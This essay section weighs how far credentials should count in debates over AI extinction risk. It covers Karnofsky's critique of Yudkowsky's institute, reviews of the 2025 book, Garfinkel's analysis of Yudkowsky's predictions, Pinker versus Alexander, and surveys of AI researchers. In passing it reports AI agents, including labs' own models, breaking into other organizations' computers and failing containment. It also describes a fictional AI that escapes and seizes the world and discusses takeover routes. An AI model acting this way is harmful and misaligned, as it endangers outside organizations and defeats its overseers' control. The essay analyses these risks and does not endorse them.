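The staff gave two reasons for having little to show. They had often changed direction, as when Yudkowsky dropped a programming language called Flare because he decided it solved the wrong problem. They also feared that publishing general advances in AI would help someone build a dangerous system. A lack of patents is weak evidence of incompetence if competent people would keep their best work secret for that reason, but a group with no insights could give the same excuse. Karnofsky suggested harmless products such as translation software, and the staff agreed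 that an outsider could fairly wait for results.

By May 2012 he had stopped leaving the arguments to people he thought better qualified. In a long post on Less Wrong, the website Yudkowsky started, Karnofsky wrote that after many discussions he no longer believed his objections were a layman's misunderstandings. He had three:

- The institute hoped to give a superintelligent AI "Friendly" goals, ones in harmony with what humans want. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, because nobody could test the theory first.
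- The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, which acts to achieve goals. He expected a tool, like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user.
- The institute's plans depended on a sudden jump to general superintelligence, which he found unlikely.

Karnofsky also complained of the organization's "lack of impressive endorsements". Yudkowsky had mentioned two famous supporters, Thiel and Kurzweil, in "Is That Your True Rejection?", but they didn't satisfy Karnofsky, who thought from their talks that both disagreed with the organization's specific views. He said clear, on-the-record statements from them would change his opinion somewhat. He saw no evidence that the staff were unusually rational, as they seemed to believe, and would have accepted business success, prestigious awards or clear innovations as evidence. He was also troubled by a 2009 theft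 of $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Karnofsky wanted signs of ability that a self-taught person could supply without a degree. He also stated in advance some of what would change his mind, which a prejudiced person has little reason to do. His use of endorsements is easier to criticize. The silence of famous researchers counts against an argument only if they have examined it, and Field's survey suggests that many researchers still hadn't done so years later. At least one relevant expert had also spoken up. In a published exchange (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn quoted Google's lead developer of general AI as telling other developers that they "really should listen" to Yudkowsky.

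Karnofsky's objections have a mixed record. His expectation that AI would remain a tool was a poor guide, since companies have built agents, some of which have broken into other organizations' computers. The institute had predicted agents, but for a partly different reason. Yudkowsky argued that an AI needs goals to think well, while companies built agents because customers will pay for them. Karnofsky's doubts about a sudden jump have held up better, since AI has improved over several years in which people could study it. Yudkowsky later came to think that building a friendly superintelligence would be difficult if not impossible, which is close to an objection Karnofsky had raised as an outsider with no training in AI.

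The institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and said the complaints were generally correct, or else that the institute hadn't answered them clearly in writing. According to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile on the Alignment Forum, the post became the most upvoted article ever on Less Wrong. Karnofsky later ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which he left in 2024 to work on security risks from AI. He had always taken the danger more seriously than the institute's ability to reduce it, which was reasonable given what he knew in 2012.

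### Reviews of the 2025 book

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. Most of the critical reviewers objected to the argument, and several never mentioned Yudkowsky's education.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare, says Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't settle how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to natural selection, which favored reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. Kraus answers that no engineer oversaw evolution or paused it to run tests and make changes. He also suspects they assume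 a sharp break between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first that could kill everyone. Without such a break, researchers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer.

Collier worries about superintelligence herself, but in *More Was Possible*, her review for Asterisk, she also complains that the book hardly defends its assumption that AI will suddenly race ahead of humans. Yudkowsky replied that his argument doesn't depend on this assumption, and she disagrees. She also objects that his conclusion has stayed the same while the technology changed completely. The book treats it as ominous that engineers grow modern AI by training rather than design it by hand, yet in 2006 Yudkowsky expected people to design AI by hand and reached the same conclusion.

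That pattern doesn't show that he is wrong, since a good argument may apply to both kinds of system. But if he would have predicted doom either way, his continued confidence isn't extra evidence that modern AI is dangerous. People who treat it as his expert reaction to the new technology give it too much weight.

Transformer's *Book Review* is sympathetic to the book's warning but finds that the book makes too many unsupported assumptions. For instance, it questions why an AI with alien goals would exterminate people, when people keep monkeys around. A commenter replied that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that some complex systems are impossible to predict efficiently, so more intelligence wouldn't bring total control. It also mentions that Yudkowsky dropped out of high school, but in a passage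 on how he may have sped up AI development.

Transformer also complains that the book's fantasy-novel flourishes "do not project competence". Such flourishes affect credibility, much as non-standard grammar does in Anderson's example. People who spend years at a university usually learn to write in a style that reviewers find competent. Yudkowsky didn't have that education, so a reader who takes his style as evidence about his reasoning may be penalizing him for lacking it, even without thinking about degrees.

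The journalist James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, comes closest to an objection about expertise. He says that the authors skip over why safeguards would fail and make confident recommendations on subjects they admit are outside their expertise. He is referring to their proposal that nuclear powers should threaten to attack any country that continues dangerous AI research, which he thinks could start a nuclear war. It is fair to criticize them for going beyond their expertise, but the same criticism would apply equally to a professor of computer science who made this proposal.

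In his New Statesman review, *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) dismisses Yudkowsky as not "a serious person" and dwells on his Harry Potter fan fiction, his erotic fiction and his admirers. None of these is much evidence about AI. Watkins also says he can't tell whether AI will one day kill everyone, so by his own account he hasn't shown that Yudkowsky's thesis is false. The review isn't enough to tell whether Watkins's motive is bad enough to make this prejudice in Fricker's sense, but a reader who lowered her estimate of AI risk because of the fan fiction would be giving Yudkowsky a credibility deficit.

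Others disregard the author entirely. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* holds that the only question that matters about a claim like this one is whether it is true.

These reviews are weak evidence about how academics treat self-taught researchers. Professors who refuse to read the book because its author has no degree don't review it, so the reviewers had already decided to consider it. They also wrote after Hinton and Bengio had made the subject respectable. But the reviews suggest that by 2025 an author without a degree could have an extreme claim about AI examined in detail, and that a degree wouldn't have satisfied this author's best critics.

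### Who works on AI risk now

MIRI is no longer typical of the field. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalls that while advising on grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than a group with an "army of bright-eyed Harvard grads" or one with Hinton as its spokesman. MIRI answered that it offered "moral clarity". So self-taught researchers now compete for money with better-credentialed people who share many of their worries.

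Many of those people entered the field because of Yudkowsky. The New York Times profile describes employees of leading AI companies who say, a little sheepishly, that his Harry Potter story inspired their careers. Some of his readers joined MIRI, while others went to OpenAI and Google and gained the institutional standing he lacks. Collier calls him "inarguably the founder of the field", but says most of its researchers now have important disagreements with MIRI.

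Researchers still do not need a doctorate to enter the field. Anthropic's job advertisements for researchers have asked for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, accepts people without doctorates. Chris Olah, who has no degree, became a co-founder of Anthropic and a leading figure in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Other people could judge his work by its results, as they could with Kokotajlo's forecasts and Jordan's training method.

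In such a field, a missing PhD is weak evidence against a researcher. In the invented example, it lowered the chance of competence only from 25 to 16 percent. It is even weaker evidence if a lab has tested and hired her, or if an experienced mentor has supervised her research. A self-taught writer who publishes alone has passed no such check. People who treat both simply as "people without PhDs" are ignoring better information about each.

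### Yudkowsky's past predictions

A researcher's track record can substitute for a credential, but it can also count against them. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argues that people shouldn't trust Yudkowsky's estimates more than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He wrote the post after Yudkowsky began saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. The table lists his main examples from Yudkowsky's track record.

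| Period | What Yudkowsky claimed | Garfinkel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default | Wrong |
| 2001 | His small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| 2008 | A small team with little computing power would build an AI that rewrote its own code and took over abruptly | Very likely wrong |
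| Early 2010s | The chance of doom was around 50 percent, on arguments he presented as close to decisive | The arguments had important gaps |
| Mid-2010s | Theorems about rational choice strongly support the case for AI risk | The theorems imply little about real AI systems |

Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky had not publicly taken these mistakes into account, although Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel acknowledges that Yudkowsky was only about twenty in 1999, but still thinks the nanotechnology prediction is informative because it closely resembles the later one about AI.

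Critics sometimes make that prediction sound worse than it was. Shariatmadari's (2025) Guardian review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". In the passage that Garfinkel quotes, Yudkowsky gives that date as his guess for when nanotechnology would arrive. He expected people to misuse it but gave no date for extinction. Shariatmadari's argument depends little on the error, since he accepts that a serial doom-monger may still be right.

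Garfinkel calls his own examples "cherry-picked", which limits what they can show. Someone who gets 90 of 100 predictions right still makes ten mistakes, so a critic could list five mistakes by a good forecaster as well as by a poor one. The examples would be more informative if they were the main beliefs that guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. Garfinkel had the impression that they were, but he left the claim out of the post because he wasn't sure he could defend it.

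The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. Cautious people have cleaner records partly because they make fewer bold claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but recommended correcting for it. If Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be, a listener can treat his 90 percent as 45 percent and still learn from his ideas.

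Another researcher, Rohin Shah, replied that the numbers matter when people have to make decisions now. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, work to prevent extinction from a pandemic helps in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is below 50 percent, that work could help in more than half. A funder who defers to the wrong estimate could abandon a very valuable project.

Both points are sound because they concern different ways of relying on an expert. Yudkowsky's record of noticing neglected problems is a good reason to read him but a poor reason to adopt his probability estimates, since a person may be early to an idea because he becomes confident on little evidence.

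After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't done enough to support his conclusion about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky. He said he should have explained how he chose the examples, and that he would add caveats to the one about rational choice or drop it. He stood by his view that the record suggests a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions.

Later events have mostly counted against Yudkowsky's account of how AI would develop. Collier notes that Yudkowsky expected AI to spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but it has spent years there. He also doubted neural networks for a long time, and has admitted that this was a mistake.

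His fictional scenario has done better in one respect. In the 2025 book, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis when it finishes training, and then escapes and takes over the world. In November 2026, a little over a year later, Alpöge and Claude produced the proof of the hypothesis that the Lean community certified. Kraus called other parts of the story unrealistic, such as a company that does no real safety testing and intelligence agencies that always blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers. So far he seems right, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed break-ins by their own models. But the containment failures that Mills's sources described are the kind of trouble Yudkowsky predicted.

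These incidents are only weak evidence for his view over milder ones. Suppose such break-ins were 90 percent likely by now if he is right, and 60 percent likely if AI will cause serious trouble that people can notice and fix. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5 in his favor.

### The case that the discount is earned

David Thorstad, an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt University (Bio(un)ethical, *#18 David Thorstad*), has made the fullest case for discounting this kind of work on his blog. He criticizes effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded much of the research on AI risk. He says many of its central texts appeared on blogs and forums, often written by young authors who lack advanced degrees in the subject and cite one another more than they cite scholarly work.

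Thorstad's main complaint is about peer review. At a journal, anonymous specialists can reject a paper or insist on changes before anyone else reads it. On a forum, anyone may comment, but usually only after publication and without the power to block it. When a foundation pays experts to review a report, it often tells the author who the reviewers are, which gives them a reason to be kind. Thorstad points to studies of American medical research grants and four leading economics journals in which reviewers' scores predicted later citations.

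Citations measure attention as well as quality, and Uchida's and Pleskac's experiments found that reviewers often disagree. Peer review is therefore a weaker filter than Thorstad suggests. It may still be better than no review, especially for catching claims that specialists refuted long ago, since an isolated writer could easily miss the refutation.

The community has engaged with criticism, however. Its members made Karnofsky's attack on the Singularity Institute their most upvoted article, and their long debate over Garfinkel's post led him to revise some of his claims. But most of these critics already shared many of the community's assumptions. Karnofsky complained that the institute put too little effort into engaging people who disagreed with it.

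Thorstad's complaint about peer review applies to how people publish, not who they are. He says his own blog posts take about four hours and his academic papers about four months, and he doesn't expect readers to trust them equally. By the same standard, readers should trust a professor's hastily posted forecast less, but not a self-taught researcher's peer-reviewed paper.

He also thinks money has made credentials in this field less informative. Donors have founded research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge and paid for prizes and conference sessions, all of which lend authority to topics that scholars might otherwise have taken less seriously. If he is right, a post at one of these institutes is weaker evidence that other academics value the holder's subject, though the institute may still have chosen a very able person.

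### The case that the discount is excessive

Yudkowsky has long held that advanced AI could be dangerous enough to deserve serious work. People who laughed at this around 2010 probably gave him less credence than his arguments supported. Karnofsky had no training in AI and a low opinion of the institute, but he still took the danger seriously. Tallinn spent several days looking around the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal, according to the institute's staff, and became a donor when he couldn't find one. Hinton and Bengio's later alarm is weaker evidence that Yudkowsky deserved more credence in 2010, because they had seen much more capable AI than existed then.

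Yudkowsky's supporters also can't settle the matter by pointing to his influence. He introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who became their first major investor, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has called him "critical in the decision" to start that company. This shows that powerful people listened to him, but not that he was right.

Yudkowsky is nearly certain that AI will cause extinction, and told the New York Times reporter that there was a 99.5 percent chance of AI killing him. Someone who starts at 10 percent would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,800 to reach that figure. Garfinkel, who thinks the risk deserves extremely serious attention, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits. A person can give Yudkowsky's figure little weight without underrating him, but should give it equally little weight when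 it comes from a credentialed computer scientist such as Yampolskiy.

Listeners can mistakenly extend this discount to everyone else who worries about AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, respond to critics who say their company's work will destroy the world. They answer Yudkowsky and Soares because the AI safety community has no standard argument but does have Yudkowsky as its "central figure". That choice is convenient for a company under attack, since his position is more extreme than most. A reader who finds his certainty absurd has learned very little about a researcher who puts the risk at 5 percent for other reasons. Garfinkel warns that extreme estimates can lead people to dismiss the whole subject, and thinks some people make too much of Yudkowsky's lack of traditional credentials.

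It is hard to say how much readers discount Yudkowsky for lacking a degree, because he also differs from most professors in his tone, his confidence and where he publishes. An experimenter could isolate the effect of credentials by giving readers the same text about AI risk and randomly describing its author as a professor, a lab researcher or a self-taught writer, much as Huber and colleagues did with Smith and Inoua. If readers believed the text more under one label than another, that would show that they respond to the label, but not that they underrate the self-taught writer. To test that, the experimenter would need many texts by real authors of each kind, with predictions that come due within months, to compare how much readers believed each group with how often it was right.

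## Credentialed skeptics of AI risk

People who dismiss AI risk often argue both that a great computer scientist isn't worried and that the people who are worried are amateurs, but these two arguments about credentials depend on different premises.

The argument from an eminent person's doubt needs three:

1. His credential covers the question, so that people like him are right about it more often than others.
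2. The hearer has also counted people with similar credentials who disagree with him.
3. She can't judge his reasons for herself. If she can, most of the evidence is in the reasons.

The argument from missing credentials needs two others:

1. The people who take the risk seriously do lack credentials.
2. Credentialed people have examined the thesis, and more of them would support it if it were true.

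If self-taught writers support false theses as readily as true ones, their support is no evidence either way. But silence from people who would have noticed that a thesis was true can count against it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger from AI is real. She also thinks the chance that some leading AI scientists would sound the alarm is 80 percent if the danger is real and 30 percent if it isn't. If none of them does, she should lower her estimate to about 3 percent.

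That was a fair argument in 2005, to the extent that leading scientists had looked at the question. But Hinton and Bengio have since warned of the risk, and by the same figures the hearer should have raised her estimate to 23 percent. If she stays at 3 percent, she needs another reason. She also can't combine this argument with the one based on LeCun's doubt, because Hinton has the same award.

### LeCun's engineering argument

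Among prominent skeptics, LeCun has the credential that comes closest to covering the question. He has argued for years that large language models won't reach human-level intelligence, and that engineers can give later systems objectives and guardrails that keep them under control. He blames the recent break-ins by AI agents on bad engineering. If he is right about language models, the danger is further off than Hinton thinks, and people have more time to prepare.

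His point about engineering supports a low estimate only if somebody does the engineering well. OpenAI and Anthropic had the money and motive to prevent the break-ins but failed to. An award for training neural networks has little bearing on whether competing companies will take enough care.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, mentions LeCun once, in parentheses, noting that he "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried". Alexander hints that money explains LeCun's view, but LeCun held it long before he had the company. Alexander uses the same kind of history to defend Dario Amodei, who was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. If that defense works for Amodei, it mostly works for LeCun too, though LeCun worked for Facebook's parent company for much of the time before he had his own.

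### Pinker's letter and Alexander's reply

Steven Pinker is a psychologist at Harvard and Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who co-wrote *AI 2027*, so neither has a credential in AI. On September 20, 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on social media to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he said such debates reward zingers. He suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions instead of winning over an audience.

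In one of the four arguments in his letter, Pinker says that believers in doom treat intelligence as a single quantity and extrapolate it from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answers that he needs only a much simpler claim. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good argument that progress will stop just short of the human level. He adds that abilities tend to rise together, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

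Alexander has the stronger argument. It doesn't require an AI to be omniscient, and it depends little on whether one general ability has improved or many separate ones. But Pinker's point about experiments limits what Alexander can conclude. An AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis without physical experiments, but to make a pathogen that kills everyone, it would probably have to run tests in the physical world, which take time and which people might notice.

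Pinker also asks whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. His field is relevant here, because people's desire for power may come from evolution rather than intelligence. However, the argument from instrumental convergence requires only that an AI find power useful for some other goal.

Pinker also distrusts numerical estimates of AI risk. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) reports that he calls them "moods with decimal points". Hinton might agree, since he called estimates like his own a "wild guess". But Pinker's letter also calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", which amounts to giving them a very low probability, and he has no basis for that if nobody can estimate the risk.

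In November, Pinker (2026) followed up with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He then says that the forecast's most likely year was 2027, "about six weeks from now", but adds that the forecasters' median dates were somewhat later. The killing in the quoted passage happens in mid-2030, but a reader could easily take 2027 for the predicted date of extinction. The choice of passage also makes the thesis look weaker than it is, because any story that detailed is almost certain to be wrong in its details, while Alexander's estimate of between one in five and one in three is for extinction by any route.

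Both men mostly give reasons. In his letter, Pinker doesn't mention his Harvard chair, and he tells Alexander that attacking an idea isn't the same as attacking a person. He is less careful in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). There he gives a reason, that the arguments pile up dubious assumptions, but he also criticizes the people who make them for sharing bad habits and members with the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Alexander accuses him of something worse, which is making or promoting claims that people who fear AI can't be trusted because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker says the accusation puzzles him. Anyone who did lower their estimate of AI risk for that reason would be making a plain mistake.

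Pinker's admirers cite his credentials for him. On the podcast page *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduces Pinker's doubts along with his chair, his membership of the National Academy of Sciences and his place on *Time*'s list of influential people. Alexander uses this standing to criticize Pinker, saying he would like to see him square his writing on AI with his "status as one of America's top public intellectuals". He treats eminence as a reason to be careful, which is fair, rather than as evidence about AI.

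Alexander's most useful evidence about Pinker is his record of predictions. According to Alexander, Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much better than it was at the time. In 2022 they argued about whether later models would still fail at problems such as adding one trophy to two. Pinker guessed that they would, but GPT-4 solved them easily. Alexander chose these examples as an opponent, just as Garfinkel chose Yudkowsky's mistakes, and they concern how capable AI will become, not whether people can control it. They are still a good reason to discount Pinker's expectations about the pace of progress, and his Harvard chair in psychology does not offset them.

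### Kaplan's interview

Jerry Kaplan has worked on AI for almost fifty years. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) introduces him by citing his 1979 doctorate (one of the first in the field), the companies he co-founded and his teaching at Stanford. She tells him she wanted his opinion because he is a veteran of the industry.

Kaplan calls the public debate a "clown show" in which everyone has different interests. He says it is "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will come alive, realize that people are exploiting them and rise up. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, though he considers AI agents different. He wants people to concentrate on nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and on who is liable when a product causes harm.

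This is sensible advice about near-term risks, and Kaplan is right to distinguish chatbots from agents. But Hinton and Yudkowsky don't defend the fear he calls nonsense. Their arguments don't require an AI to be alive or to resent anybody, only to pursue the wrong goal competently. Someone who trusts Kaplan completely about machines coming to life has therefore learned little about the risk of an AI pursuing the wrong goal.

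Kaplan's experience is also less relevant to AI risk than its length suggests. One of his companies, Teknowledge, sold expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by human specialists. Nobody has to guess what goals such a program learned in training, because it isn't trained in that way. Cantrill's complaint that Hinton speaks beyond his experience applies at least as well to Kaplan. Kaplan's Stanford course is about the social and economic effects of AI, so he is better placed to discuss jobs and regulation than the goals an AI system might learn.

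### When the credentials match

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio won the same award for the same body of work, so a listener can't use it to favor one of them over the others. Suppose she starts with a 10 percent chance that the risk is serious, and thinks a laureate would be alarmed with 60 percent probability if it were serious and 30 percent if it weren't. LeCun's doubt lowers her estimate to 6 percent. Hinton's alarm raises it to 11 percent, and Bengio's raises it to 20 percent if he reached his view independently. Hinton and Bengio have probably influenced each other, so she should end up between 11 and 20 percent, not far from where she began.

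The credentials on each side therefore nearly cancel out as evidence about how large the risk is, but together they are still evidence that the question isn't foolish. Distinguished scientists often disagree about open questions, so it is much less surprising for one laureate to dismiss a good question than for distinguished scientists to take a foolish one seriously.

Suppose another hearer is 90 percent sure that worrying about AI risk is foolish. She thinks a laureate would take a foolish question in or near his field seriously 5 percent of the time, and an open one 50 percent of the time. LeCun's dismissal raises her confidence from 90 to 94 percent. Hinton's concern then lowers it to 63 percent, and Bengio's, if independent, to 15. Pauling's campaign for vitamin C shows that a single laureate can fall for a bad idea, but shared concern among several is harder to dismiss. Stuart Russell,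 who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, adds to that evidence. He was warning about advanced AI years before Hinton and Bengio were, so he can't have copied them, although they may have learned from him.

LeCun's doubt also counts against the other extreme, the view that doom is nearly certain. If the case for that view were as plain as Yudkowsky thinks, a scientist of LeCun's ability who had argued about it for years should have seen it.

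*The AI Risk Spectrum* puts LeCun's estimate of the risk below 0.01 percent, and even the lowest figure Hinton gave in 2026, 1 percent, is over a hundred times higher. At least one of them has made a serious error despite an impeccable record. That is a reason to trust credentials less on this question, but not to trust people without credentials more, since they disagree with one another as well.

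### How a list of names misleads

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists eleven people's estimates of the chance of doom. An alarmed writer could cite Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent, Yudkowsky at over 95 and Dan Hendrycks, another safety researcher, at over 80. A calmer writer could cite Bengio at 20 percent and Amodei at 10 to 25, and a skeptic could cite LeCun alone. The list also includes Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, neither of whom is an AI researcher. Such lists leave out most researchers because people get onto them by being well known and willing to state a number.

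A writer can do the same thing with Hinton alone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces him by his Nobel Prize and his Turing Award and gives his estimate as 50 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10 to 20 percent, Alexander quotes a range of 10 to 50 percent from 2023, and in October 2026 Hinton said 1 percent. These estimates come from different years and don't all use the same definition of the outcome, but a writer can cite the same prizes in support of any of them.

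Journalists also choose which experts to feature in headlines. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports a warning from "AI pioneers" about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers chosen for their range of views, found them divided on whether such an explosion is possible and when it might come. A reader who saw only Olson's article might wrongly assume that the field agrees.

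Even a large sample can be misleading if its members selected themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who came to a discussion of the subject at Harvard. Before the event, they put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent.

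### What AI researchers say in surveys

That 5 percent comes from the best-known survey of the field, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Researchers at University College London (UCL) later ran a larger survey with different questions.

| Survey | People who answered | Question | Result |
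|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | Median of 5%, or 10% for one version |
| Its 2024 successor | 1,580 | The same | Over half said at least 10% |
| UCL, 2024 | 4,260 | Does AI have more benefits or more risks? | 54% more benefits, 33% about equal, 9% more risks |
| UCL, 2024 | 3,718 | What worries you most about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk |

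Going by the 2024 figure that Alexander reports, the median seems to have risen from 5 percent to at least 10 percent in a year, unless that figure comes from the version of the question that already had a median of 10 percent in 2023. The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents give very high answers. In 2023, the 1,321 people who answered one version had a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

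Most researchers who received these surveys didn't respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the first survey, puts its 2023 response rate at 15 percent and UCL's at 4 percent. She has an interest in defending her own work, but she took precautions against selection bias. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents received $50. About 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Even if every researcher who didn't reply thinks the risk is zero, about 1,400 published AI researchers put it at 5 percent or more, so amateurs aren't the only people who worry about it.

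Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the framing of the question and the survey's ties to effective altruism. Framing can affect the answers. In an experiment Grace mentions, people who saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates of extinction risk that were almost a million times lower. She knows of only one such result and doubts that it would hold up widely, but it is a good reason not to treat the 5 percent figure as a measurement.

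The UCL survey is compatible with Grace's results, although it seems to contradict them. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers "Our survey suggests not", because so few researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. But a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about misuse, which she may consider almost certain. Karanam also counted worries about alignment and control (4.0 percent) and about people losing their power to act (1.0 percent) separately. The answers on benefits and risks that Tech Brew (2025) reports are also compatible with Grace's results, because someone may expect AI to do far more good than harm and still see a small chance of disaster.

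Respondents to Grace's survey who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate, 5 percent, as everyone else. This is her strongest reply to the charge that worried activists biased the result, but it also means that careful study of the arguments didn't produce the result. Only 10.3 percent of respondents called the subject a particular interest. Grace calls the forecasts unreliable but thinks they are still worth hearing, because they refute the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, and because policymakers have to act on somebody's guesses about the future anyway.

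Researchers may have become more cautious since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They could want that for reasons other than extinction, such as unemployment, so we can't infer from it how likely they think a catastrophe is.

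### Selective appeals to authority

Some people who used to say that credentials don't matter now often mention Hinton's Nobel Prize. This may be a fair answer to an opponent's own standard, even though it looks inconsistent. If a skeptic says that no serious scientist believes in AI risk, an advocate can name Hinton without thinking that prizes prove anything. His example refutes the skeptic's claim but doesn't show that the risk is real.

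An advocate may also treat credentials differently depending on her audience. Even Yudkowsky accepts that readers who can't follow an argument have to rely on authority. The advocate can therefore ask an engineer to ignore her own lack of a degree and read the paper, and tell a busy politician that two Turing laureates are worried. She is inconsistent if she expects the politician to raise his estimate of the risk because of Hinton's prize but not to lower it because of LeCun's.

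*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes close to this. It introduces Bengio as a Turing Award winner and the most cited living scientist, then quotes Amodei, Altman and Musk to show that company leaders are worried too. It doesn't mention LeCun, who shared the award, in that passage. The passage also cites survey results, which are better evidence of what researchers in the field think than the views of any of the people named.

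Alexander appeals to the Turing Award for a narrower purpose, to refute the theory that AI companies invented the danger to raise their share prices. Philip Ball comes close to this theory in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* when he calls the danger a story imposed by the industry. To refute it, Alexander needs worried experts outside the companies, and LeCun's disagreement doesn't affect this argument. Bengio is a good example, but Hinton is a weaker one than Alexander suggests, because he worked at Google until he resigned to speak out.

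Skeptics can be selective in the opposite direction. They may say that self-taught writers lack expertise, that lab employees have an interest in raising alarm, and that laureates are speaking outside their fields. Each objection is sometimes right, and there is no inconsistency when different skeptics make them, as is usually the case. But a skeptic who uses all three has ruled out almost everyone whose warning could count.

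He might reply that he won't listen to someone without a credential, but that having one isn't enough to make him believe them. A patient can refuse to let an unlicensed surgeon operate and still doubt a licensed one's diagnosis. That position is consistent, but once people with the credential he asked for have made the argument, he can no longer cite Yudkowsky's lack of a degree as a reason to reject it, and has to say what is wrong with the argument itself.
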